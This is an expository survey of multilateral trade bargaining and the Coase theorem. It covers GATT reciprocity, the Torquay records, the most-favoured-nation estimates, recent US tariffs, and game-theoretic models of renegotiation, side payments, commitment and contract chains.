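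Reciprocity keeps a tariff deal between countries A and C from harming a third country, B, or giving it a free benefit. In Bagwell and Staiger's sense, a deal is reciprocal if each country's imports and exports rise by equal value at the old world prices. For example, A buys cloth worth 100 more and C buys wheat worth 100 more. The extra demand for the two goods balances, so their relative price does not change. Because of the most-favoured-nation rule, B's exporters receive the same world price as C's, and the deal could affect B only through that price, which has not changed.

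A country can also balance its concessions across all its partners rather than with each one. Suppose A wants a tariff cut from B, B wants one from C, and C wants one from A. No pair has anything to exchange, but all three can gain if each makes the cut that another wants. Bagwell and colleagues call this multilateral reciprocity, and GATT officials at the time presented it as one of the main advantages of negotiating simultaneously in one place.

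Reciprocity also leaves less to bargain over, because it fixes the terms on which countries exchange access to their markets. A country cannot get better terms by misstating how much trade it wants, and may end up with too much or too little. In *Multilateral Trade Bargaining and Dominant Strategies*, Bagwell and Staiger identify outcomes that countries can reach by making proposals that are best for them whatever the others propose. The countries then rebalance their offers so that they are reciprocal overall.

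This simplicity can lead to an inefficient outcome. If one country wants much less additional trade than its partners do, nobody can make it import more, so its partners have to accept less trade than they want. Bagwell and colleagues developed the argument in a model with only two goods, and wrote in 2015 that it still needed to be extended to many goods.

### What the Torquay records show

The WTO has declassified the bargaining records of the early GATT rounds. Staiger (2018) reports in *Multilateral Tariff Bargaining* that the first five rounds, between 1947 and 1961, involved more than 1,500 pairs of countries and produced over 70,000 tariff cuts. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu examined the third round, held in Torquay, England, in 1950 and 1951. Over ten months, 37 parties held 299 negotiations covering thousands of products.

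Countries haggled surprisingly little. A country that made an offer on a product made an average of 1.4 offers on it to each partner, and never more than five. On average, countries asked their partners to reduce a tariff to about 55% of its existing level. The opening offers would have reduced it to 82%, and the final agreements reduced it to 81%.

The bargaining was mostly about which products to include. Across all country pairs, countries made offers on 19,560 combinations of product and partner and agreed on 13,030. In 82% of counter-proposals, countries changed their offers and left their requests alone. Some offers stayed unchanged for months. The United States and Denmark exchanged offers on 8 November 1950, changed nothing, and signed on 31 March 1951, when many other deals were also closing.

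In the published version of *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2020) suggest that governments behaved less strategically than bargaining theory usually assumes, as one would expect if reciprocity had removed much of the reason to bluff. Staiger quotes the GATT scholar Gerard Curzon, who wrote in 1966 that countries began with their maximum offers and withdrew some of them when other countries rejected their requests. In older two-country talks, they had started low and raised their offers gradually.

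A small number of offers does not necessarily mean that the offers were honest, though, since some models of strategic delay also predict little back-and-forth. The records may also omit informal bargaining. In March 1951, for example, the head of the British delegation sent the Americans a revised list of requests in a secret cable that is not in the records. However, over 95% of the final agreed US tariff rates appear earlier in the records as a request or an offer, so the records probably include most of the important proposals.

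The failure of the talks between the United States and Britain tested whether countries were relying on other countries' deals. The Americans wanted Britain to reduce the special tariff advantages it gave other Commonwealth countries, and found the British response disappointing. American talks with Australia and New Zealand also failed. These failures should not have affected other pairs if every deal had already balanced on its own. But countries that had expected to benefit from the cuts these four would make for each other should have tried to restore the balance.

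Bagwell and colleagues assumed that the news spread on 18 February 1951, the day after Britain's last move. Apart from the three failed negotiations, the United States had offers on 2,333 combinations of product and partner at that point and 2,396 at the end. Many late offers from France offset a fall from 2,282 to 1,856 among the other countries. France had spent much of the round trying to renegotiate earlier tariff cuts, so there is a case for leaving it out, but the other countries' apparent retreat shows up in the total only if France is excluded.

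Evidence from the other side does not depend on France in this way. Staiger reports that the four countries in the failed talks redirected their offers to outside countries. After the breakdown, a product that one of the four had offered in those talks was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than its other products to be newly offered to an outside country. Bagwell and colleagues conclude that the negotiators had been counting on indirect benefits. They acknowledge that countries could have reacted the same way if they had affected each other's gains without aiming for overall balance.

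Free-riding should have made it harder to reach a deal on products with many small suppliers, but Bagwell and colleagues found no evidence of a major problem in the American offers or their failure rate. The principal-supplier rule may have helped. For 79% of the products on which the United States made an offer, at least one of the two largest suppliers at Torquay received it. On the other products, smaller suppliers sometimes took the lead.

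### Estimating the effect of the clause

The Torquay records do not show what would have happened without the most-favoured-nation rule. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, estimated this for the later Uruguay Round (1986–1994), using a model of world trade in 1990. In the model, seven pairs drawn from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia bargain over 151 tariffs. Each pair reaches the Nash bargaining solution while taking the other pairs' deals as given.

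Under the most-favoured-nation rule, tariff cuts negotiated by one pair of countries also help outsiders. For example, if the United States reduces the tariffs it is negotiating with the EU by enough to lower its own welfare by 1 unit, the EU gains 0.59 units and the rest of the world gains 0.98. Countries and regions that did not bargain received about 35% of the round's total gains. Because each pair ignored the benefit to outsiders, tariffs fell too little, and the round achieved only about a fifth of the possible increase in world income.

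Without the most-favoured-nation rule, two countries can cut tariffs for each other alone, which takes trade from outsiders. The pair ignores this harm, so it cuts too far. The next table compares outcomes with and without the rule. In the first row, each tariff is weighted by the trade it affects, and a fall of more than 100% means that countries on average subsidise imports from their partners.

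| Change from 1990 | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average tariff | −20% | −130% |
| World real income | +0.06% | −0.02% |
| Japan | +0.10% | +0.32% |
| European Union | +0.02% | +0.06% |
| United States | +0.01% | −0.13% |
| Canada | +0.02% | −0.49% |
| Australia | +0.06% | −1.71% |

Bagwell and colleagues found that dropping the most-favoured-nation rule would seem attractive to each country if it looked at its deals one at a time. The losses appear only when every pair of countries drops it. The same problem arises when a supplier secretly sells each shop too much, except that in tariff bargaining the outsiders to each deal are other countries.

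The effects are small, and the figures for individual countries are uncertain. When Bagwell and colleagues gave the two sides of each pair equal bargaining power, instead of using their estimates, Australia gained 0.18% without the rule and Japan lost 0.24%. World income still fell, by 0.07%. The model assumes that governments care only about national income, but a government that wants to protect a particular industry might view the same tariff cuts differently. The model's predicted tariff changes had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual changes.

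### Tariff bindings in 2025 and 2026

Governments have always had some freedom to withdraw from tariff bindings. At Torquay, most countries renegotiated fewer than ten earlier commitments, while France renegotiated about 200. A government that withdraws a concession is normally expected to offer another in exchange. If it doesn't, its partners may withdraw concessions of similar value.

Bagwell and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the countries in their model abandoned their bindings on the tariffs under negotiation and each set the rate best for itself. The average American tariff on these products would rise from 4.5% to 17.5% and the European one from 6.5% to 21.9%. Every country would be worse off, and world income would fall by 0.5%.

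In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered an extra tariff of at least 10% on goods from most countries, although US bound rates averaged only about 3.4%. The new rates also differed from country to country, contrary to the most-favoured-nation rule. After separate negotiations, most goods from Britain faced 10%, while most from the EU and Japan faced 15%. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law the president had used did not authorise tariffs. The ruling rested on US law, not on the tariff bindings, and the president then imposed a temporary 10% tariff under another law.

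The WTO could do little to enforce them either. Its members appoint appeal judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked new appointments, so the appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can therefore appeal and leave it unresolved. Even so, the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, estimated in 2025 that about 72% of world trade in goods still took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80%.

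## Renegotiation, side payments and efficient outcomes

In the model of the Uruguay Round, countries could bargain only in pairs and only over tariffs. Each pair ignored what its deal did to everyone else, and the round achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. If parties could sign any contract, with any payments, many economists would expect them to reach the efficient outcome. This idea is called the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase, who set out the argument in 1960.

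Suppose a developer would gain 15 by building a workshop, and the noise would cost a neighbour 20. If the neighbour can forbid the workshop, the developer cannot offer enough to change her mind. If the developer has the right to build, the neighbour can pay it between 15 and 20 not to. The developer does not build in either case, and the law affects only whether the neighbour pays.

Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five conditions for the Coase theorem: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences known to everyone, and rational parties. They tested the first condition in an experiment and found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

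The list does not specify whether the parties can change a contract after signing it. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. In larger groups, a common assumption is that an agreement stays in force until all its signers consent to change it. The signers can then replace a wasteful contract with a better one. Whether they do depends on how the contract affects people who did not sign it.

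### Deals that nobody can reopen

In *Binding Agreements II*, Ray (2006) asks whether the theorem holds when groups of any size can make binding agreements. In his model, a party can propose a deal to any group that includes itself. If everyone in the group accepts, the group leaves with its earnings and nobody can reopen the deal. Otherwise, the first party to refuse makes the next proposal.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, could earn 120 together, any two could earn 100, and a firm alone earns nothing. The discount factor δ is 0.9. If A makes an offer only to B, they bargain as in Rubinstein's game, so A keeps 52.6 and B accepts 47.4. If A also includes C, it has to give C 47.4 as well, because C could refuse and make an offer to one of the others. A would then keep only 25.3, so it leaves C out, and the group loses 20. A would include C only if the three firms could earn at least 147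 together.

Ray explains that a proposer has to compensate everyone it includes, since any of them could otherwise become the proposer. It therefore considers only what is left for itself, not the total. If A were the only firm that could ever make offers, it would include both of the others, pay them almost nothing and keep the rest of the 120. Contrary to the theorem, the distribution of bargaining power can thus affect efficiency as well as the division of the surplus.

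Reopening the deal solves the problem in this example. Once A and B have a contract worth 100, they and C can replace it with one worth 120 and share the extra 20, so nobody has a reason to object. Hyndman and Ray (2007) study groups that receive payoffs while they are still negotiating and can change an agreement only with the consent of all its signers. They prove that if a group's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do, every equilibrium eventually reaches an efficient outcome and stays there, even when strategies depend on the history of play. Such strategies can support almost any division of the surplus in Shaked's three-party game, but they cannot support permanent inefficiency in Hyndman and Ray's setting.

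### The advantage of staying outside

The result is less certain to hold when one group's agreement affects people outside it. Suppose three towns share a polluted lake, and any group of them can sign a contract to clean it.

| Towns that sign | Each signer gets | Each other town gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | – | 18 |
| Two | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| None | – | 2 | 6 |

A town that stays out enjoys a cleaner lake without paying for it. If one town can permanently commit to staying out, the other two still prefer a contract between themselves, which gives them 3 each instead of 2. The first town gets 8, so the three towns together get 14 of a possible 18.

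If the two signers can reopen their contract, they can offer the first town 9 to join them and keep 4.5 each. All three gain, although the first town gets twice as much as either signer. The signers could instead cancel their contract, accept 2 each for a while, and negotiate a new agreement in which all three towns are equals. If the first town expects this, it has little to gain by holding out.

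Hyndman and Ray prove a general efficiency result for three parties with externalities, which holds because each party has enough veto power. With four parties, they find games in which every Markov equilibrium is inefficient, whatever the starting point, even though the parties can write permanently binding agreements. One relevant difference is that four parties can split into two pairs. Each pair can then change its own contract in a way that harms the other pair, because only the people who signed a contract must consent to changing it.

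Gomes (2005), in *Multilateral Contracting with Externalities*, studies contracts that any number of parties write and renegotiate over time. If a contract among all the parties is efficient, as it is for the three towns, there is no delay. The parties reach the full agreement in a finite number of rounds, and the loss disappears as they become more patient.

A contract among everyone may also be inefficient. Three firms might be harder to run as a single company than as a merged pair and an independent rival. If mergers help the firms outside them, perhaps by raising prices, each firm may prefer to let the others merge first. Gomes shows that bargaining delays arise when the contract among everyone is inefficient and contracts benefit outsiders. Part of the surplus may then be lost, no matter how little the parties lose by waiting.

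In Bloch and Gomes's *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, parties form coalitions while repeatedly playing a game in which some decisions are temporary and others, such as leaving for good, are permanent. If a party's payoff from leaving does not depend on what the others do, all Markov perfect equilibria without coordination failures are efficient, even if the parties' temporary decisions affect each other. If that payoff does depend on what the others do, all Markov perfect equilibria may be inefficient. The town's 8 is a payoff of this kind, because it depends on the other two towns signing. Segal found a similar condition for public offers, which lead to efficient contracts when an agent who refuses is unaffected by what the others sign.

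### Who has to take part

The towns could avoid the problem if all three had to attend the negotiations. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen compare compulsory with voluntary participation. With two parties, all the equilibria that meet their consistency requirement are efficient under either rule. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, in some situations all of these equilibria are inefficient. In particular, the parties tend to provide too little of a shared benefit such as clean water, because some of them stay away on purpose.

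If only two towns share a lake, neither can gain by refusing to negotiate, because there would be no contract from which it could benefit. With three towns, each can hope that the other two will sign without it and leave it with 8 instead of the 6 it would get as an equal signer.

Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest changing who owns the right to act. If a lake authority controls all discharges, a town that stays away from the talks cannot keep polluting as before, so it has less to gain from other towns' agreements. When an action requires an asset, it may be efficient for the group to own that asset. In Coase's two-party example, the workshop stayed unbuilt whoever held the legal right, but with three parties the assignment of rights can determine whether they reach the efficient outcome.

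### Promises that need no acceptance

Even two parties can fail to reach an efficient outcome if each can promise payments without the other's agreement. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let players make public, enforceable promises before a game to pay each other amounts that depend on what both players do.

In their example, two people can each pay for one unit of a shared good, such as a street light. The first light is worth 4 to each of them, the second is worth another 3, and each light costs 5. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, that person gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither contributes.

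The obvious solution is for each player to promise the other slightly more than 2 for contributing. The table lists A's payoff first. In the third column, each player has promised to pay 2.1 if the other contributes.

| Who contributes | No promises | Both promise 2.1 | A changes its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A | −1, 4 | 1.1, 1.9 | −1, 4 |
| Only B | 4, −1 | 1.9, 1.1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
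| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With these promises, each of them does better by contributing, whatever the other does. Both contribute, the payments cancel out, and each gets 2.

But A can do better by instead promising to return whatever B pays it and to pay B 1.1 if B alone contributes. The last column shows the result. Whatever B does, A is now better off not contributing. Knowing this, B contributes alone, because that gives it 0.1 rather than nothing. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

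A can undo any definite promise from B in this way, so it can always secure almost 3, and B can do the same. They can earn at most 4 together, so they cannot both get almost 3. Therefore, no pair of definite promises that leads both to contribute can be an equilibrium.

Jackson and Wilkie conclude that parties use side payments to steer a game to their own advantage, which need not produce the best result for the group. Some games have an efficient equilibrium without side payments but only inefficient ones once players can promise them. Side payments lead to efficiency in some games of price competition and some games about shared resources, but not in voluntary contributions to a public good or in Cournot competition. With three or more players, the results are closer to those of earlier work that found efficient agreements. In the published version (2005), Jackson and Wilkie stress that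 inefficient outcomes occur despite complete information and costless contracting.

Earlier economists, including Joel Guttman and Hal Varian, had found that promises to match each other's contributions could produce efficient results. Their models allowed only certain kinds of promise, so A could not have made its second promise. A wider choice of contracts therefore does not always help the group. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that groups may respond by restricting side contracts or by using outside arbitrators whose decisions bind everyone.

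A's second promise also changes B's situation without B's consent. Paltseva and Ellingsen's model builds on Jackson and Wilkie's but requires the parties to accept a contract before it takes effect. With two parties, that requirement removes the inefficiency.

### A leader who can also pay

The same conflict between private advantage and the total payoff arises when only one party can make commitments. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who publicly commits to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. A company does something similar when it sets its internal rules and bonuses before employees decide how to work.

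In their example, the leader chooses between Top and Bottom, and the follower chooses between Left, Middle and Right. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Leader chooses Top | Leader chooses Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower chooses Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower chooses Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower chooses Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader chooses Bottom, because it is better than Top whatever the follower does. The follower chooses Middle, so the leader gets 0 and the follower 2.

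The leader would like the follower to choose Left. It could commit to Bottom and pay the follower 2 for choosing Left, but that would use up its whole gain. Instead, it commits to playing Top a third of the time and Bottom the rest, and promises to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. The follower now gets two thirds on average from each choice.

- **Left:** 2/3 × 1, all of it from the payment.
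- **Middle:** 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2.
- **Right:** 2/3 × 1.

Left is as good for the follower as any other choice, and a slightly larger payment would make it strictly better. The leader gets 2/3 × (2 − 1) − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. It could get at most 0 with payments alone or with a mixed strategy alone.

The leader's best commitment halves the players' combined payoff from 2 to 1, with one player getting one third and the other two thirds. The leader loses 1 when it chooses Top, and it sometimes does so only because the risk of Top makes Middle less attractive to the follower. If the two could negotiate a contract that both had to accept, they could choose Bottom every time and share 2.

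The Coase theorem also assumes that rational parties can work out which contract is best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study how much computation the leader would need. Some of the problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the game grows.

| Situation | Leader commits to a single action | Leader commits to a mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | Easy | Easy |
| Several followers who choose at the same time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
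| Three players who commit in turn | Easy | NP-hard |
| Any number of followers, with signals from the leader | Easy | Easy |

In the last row, the leader can send each follower a private signal that depends on its own action, much like the outside device in a correlated equilibrium. The problem in the second row is hard even with only two followers and a leader that has no choice of action and decides only on the payments. The followers' reactions to each other make it hard, and these also caused trouble for von Stengel and Zamir's leader. In all four rows, everyone knows everyone's payoffs. If the followers have private information about their preferences, the problem is hard even with one follower.

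### Committing to one decision at a time

Parties can sometimes reach an efficient outcome without payments if a neutral person asks them for commitments in the right order. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) imagine a mediator who knows which decisions the parties will face, and in what order, but not what they want. Before the game starts, the mediator takes the decisions one at a time and asks the party who will make each one whether they want to commit to a choice. Commitments are voluntary, irreversible and visible to everyone. Since there are no payments, an outcome counts as efficient here if no other outcome is better for all the parties.

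In their first example, two coalition parties vote on law 1 and then on law 2, and each law needs both parties' support. Party 1 gains 3 if law 2 passes and 1 if law 1 fails. Party 2's payoffs are the same with the laws swapped.

- If both laws pass, each party gets 3.
- If both fail, each gets 1.
- If only one passes, the party that wanted it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Without commitments, Party 1 expects Party 2 to vote against law 2 whatever happens, so Party 1 votes against law 1 and both laws fail. If Party 2 can commit in advance to support law 2 whenever law 1 has passed, Party 1 supports law 1 and both parties get a payoff of 3.

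The order of the mediator's questions can matter. Suppose a supplier must build either next to a factory or in a town, and the factory then decides how to treat it. The supplier's payoff comes first.

| | Factory is tough | Factory is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier builds next to the factory** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Supplier builds in the town** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the mediator asks the supplier first, the supplier commits to the town. If it didn't, the factory would commit to being tough in both places, and the supplier would have to choose between 1 and 0. So each gets 2, although each could have had 3.

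If the mediator asks the factory about both of its decisions first, the factory commits to being tough in both places. The supplier builds next door and gets 1, while the factory gets 4. This is efficient in the sense used here, because no other outcome is better for the factory. The outcome is unfair, and the total of 5 is less than the 6 they could have had.

Arieli and colleagues prove that with two parties, whatever their payoffs, any depth-first order of commitments leads to efficient outcomes. In such an order, the mediator asks about each decision only after every decision that could follow it, and finishes one branch of the game before starting another. A game may have several depth-first orders, and they can favour different parties. In one example, whoever commits first makes the option it likes less unattractive to the other party, which then chooses the option the first party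 prefers. When the parties commit simultaneously, every equilibrium can be inefficient, as one of their examples shows.

The proof depends on having only two parties. Suppose their commitments led to one outcome when another was better for both. If the better outcome became available to the party who commits last, that party could secure at least its payoff from that outcome. The other party would also want at least its own payoff from it, so neither has a reason to steer the game towards something worse. With more parties, a third or fourth might use the new option to steer the game towards an outcome that would be much worse for one of them.

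Arieli and colleagues illustrate this with four parties, A, B, C and D. A chooses between two branches. In the first branch, C decides whether everyone gets 3 or everyone gets 1. In the second, B chooses between a deal controlled by D and a deal controlled by C. C commits first on its choice in the first branch, then D commits, then C commits on the deal it controls in the second branch, then B commits, and then A.

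1. Suppose C commits to 3 for everyone. D then commits to a deal that gives A, B and D 4 each and leaves C with −3. C can offer a rival deal that gives A 2 and B 5, but A would turn it down for the 3 in the first branch. B can foresee this and chooses D's deal, which A also prefers.
2. Suppose C commits to 1 for everyone. Its rival deal is now a real threat, because A prefers 2 to 1. The rival deal would leave both C and D with −2, so D avoids it by committing to 0 for everyone. A then chooses the first branch, and each party gets 1.
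3. C prefers 1 to −3, so it commits to 1 for everyone.

All four lose 2 because C needs a poor alternative to make its threat against D credible. Another order might lead to an efficient outcome for these payoffs. But Arieli and colleagues constructed a four-party game in which every order leads to an inefficient outcome for some set of payoffs, so a mediator who does not know the payoffs cannot choose an order that guarantees efficiency. They left the three-party case open.

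For some games, the method works with any number of parties. In a quitting game, the parties take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass the decision on. If the mediator starts with the last decision and works backwards, the outcome is always efficient.

### Chains of contracts

Often, some of the parties cannot negotiate with each other. In *Contractual Chains*, Watson (2024) asks whether contracts between pairs can still produce an efficient outcome. In his model, a network shows which pairs can talk and sign contracts. Each contract is private and sets payments between its two signers. The payments can depend on anything anyone does afterwards, but not on the terms of other contracts.

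In one example, two technology firms would benefit if their suppliers made specialised parts. Each firm can sign a contract with its own supplier, but the firms cannot contract with each other.

| Suppliers that specialise | Supplier 1 | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Supplier 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Only supplier 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Only supplier 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
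| Both | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 16 |

If supplier 2 specialises, firm 1 and supplier 1 together get 8 if supplier 1 also specialises and 9 if it does not. If supplier 2 does not specialise, they get 2 if supplier 1 specialises and 6 if it does not. Supplier 1's specialising lowers their combined payoff in both cases, so they will not sign a contract that requires it. The same is true of firm 2 and supplier 2, so neither supplier specialises, and the parties together get 4 less than if both did.

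If the two firms can also contract with each other, a chain of contracts connects everyone. Watson proves that there is a negotiating procedure with an efficient equilibrium for any connected network, any number of parties and any game in a finite collection, though not every procedure has such an equilibrium.

First, the contract between the two firms has to depend on what the suppliers do. Otherwise firm 1 could sign it, withhold the payment of at least 2 that its supplier would need, and be at least 1 better off.

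Second, the parties need to be able to revise their contracts. Watson gives each supplier a third option that brings it 9 if it has no contract and the other supplier specialises. Suppose the parties make offers in one round and accept or refuse them in the next, as in Paltseva and Ellingsen's model. A supplier who refuses at the last moment gets 9, because the other side does not find out in time. So each supplier must receive at least 9, and each firm can be sure of 2 by refusing. These minimum payoffs add up to 22, but the largest possible total is 16, so there is no efficient equilibrium. A similar problem arises in some games with four or more parties whenever each pair must settle its contract by a fixed date.

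Watson's procedure has six rounds for four parties, four to form contracts and two in which either signer can cancel. For n parties it has 2n − 2 rounds, and in some games no procedure with fewer than n − 1 rounds can work. The contracts contain two kinds of penalty. A signer pays an assurance penalty if anyone on its side of the network fails to do their part, and a smaller cancellation penalty if it withdraws.

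Suppose firm 1 will owe firm 2 an assurance penalty of 20 if supplier 1 does not specialise, but can cancel their contract for 1. If supplier 1 withdraws, firm 1 expects to owe 20, so it pays 1 to cancel. Firm 2 then cancels its own contract with supplier 2 for the same reason. Nobody specialises, and supplier 1 ends up with 4 instead of 9. If the contracts stay in place, the parties can share the 16 so that all of them do better than this, for example by giving each supplier 5 and each firm 3. Supplier 1 therefore has no reason to withdraw. The cancellation penalty rises over time, because a supplier that withdrew in the last round would leave the others no time to react. The full procedure also uses a small lottery to decide what some cancelled contracts require.

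The chance to cancel sustains the agreement here because each party can pass bad news along before it has to pay for someone else's failure. In Schelling's house sale, by contrast, the chance to cancel the bet weakened the buyer's commitment.

Watson presents the theorem as a benchmark. The procedure also has inefficient equilibria, so the parties have to coordinate on an efficient one. They also need courts that can observe everything the contracts mention. If courts can observe only some actions, there are games with three or more parties in which no procedure leads to an efficient outcome, even though suitable contracts exist. Finally, the network has to be connected, because nobody can carry a payment between two separate groups.

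### When everyone has to sign

Requiring everyone's consent also has a drawback. In Gavan (2025), *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, the parties repeatedly propose what each of them will do, and the proposals become binding when every party repeats its previous proposal. The parties lose nothing by waiting, and each may propose only actions it could eventually agree to.

Inefficient agreements can survive because each party believes that the others would not confirm anything better. No party then has a reason to propose an improvement or to confirm one proposed by another. Gavan's example is the post-Brexit trade deal between Britain and the EU, which imposed costs that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

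In the market where the price is 12 minus total output, two firms with no costs could each earn 18 by producing 3. Without an agreement, each would earn the Cournot profit of 16. Yet in Gavan's model they can sign a binding agreement to produce 6 each, which drives the price and their profits to zero. If either firm proposes something else, the other responds by proposing to produce so much that the first firm would still earn nothing.

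Firms with unequal costs have more protection. If one firm has a cost of 3 per unit and the other has none, every agreement must give the firm with no costs at least 9, though it would earn 25 without an agreement. In general, each party gets at least its payoff from the worst agreement that the others could credibly impose on it.

Gavan also considers groups of parties who can jointly change their negotiating strategies. Two firms could then move together from the zero-profit agreement to a better one, which can restore efficiency. But in some games no agreement is stable against every such group, so the model has no equilibrium.
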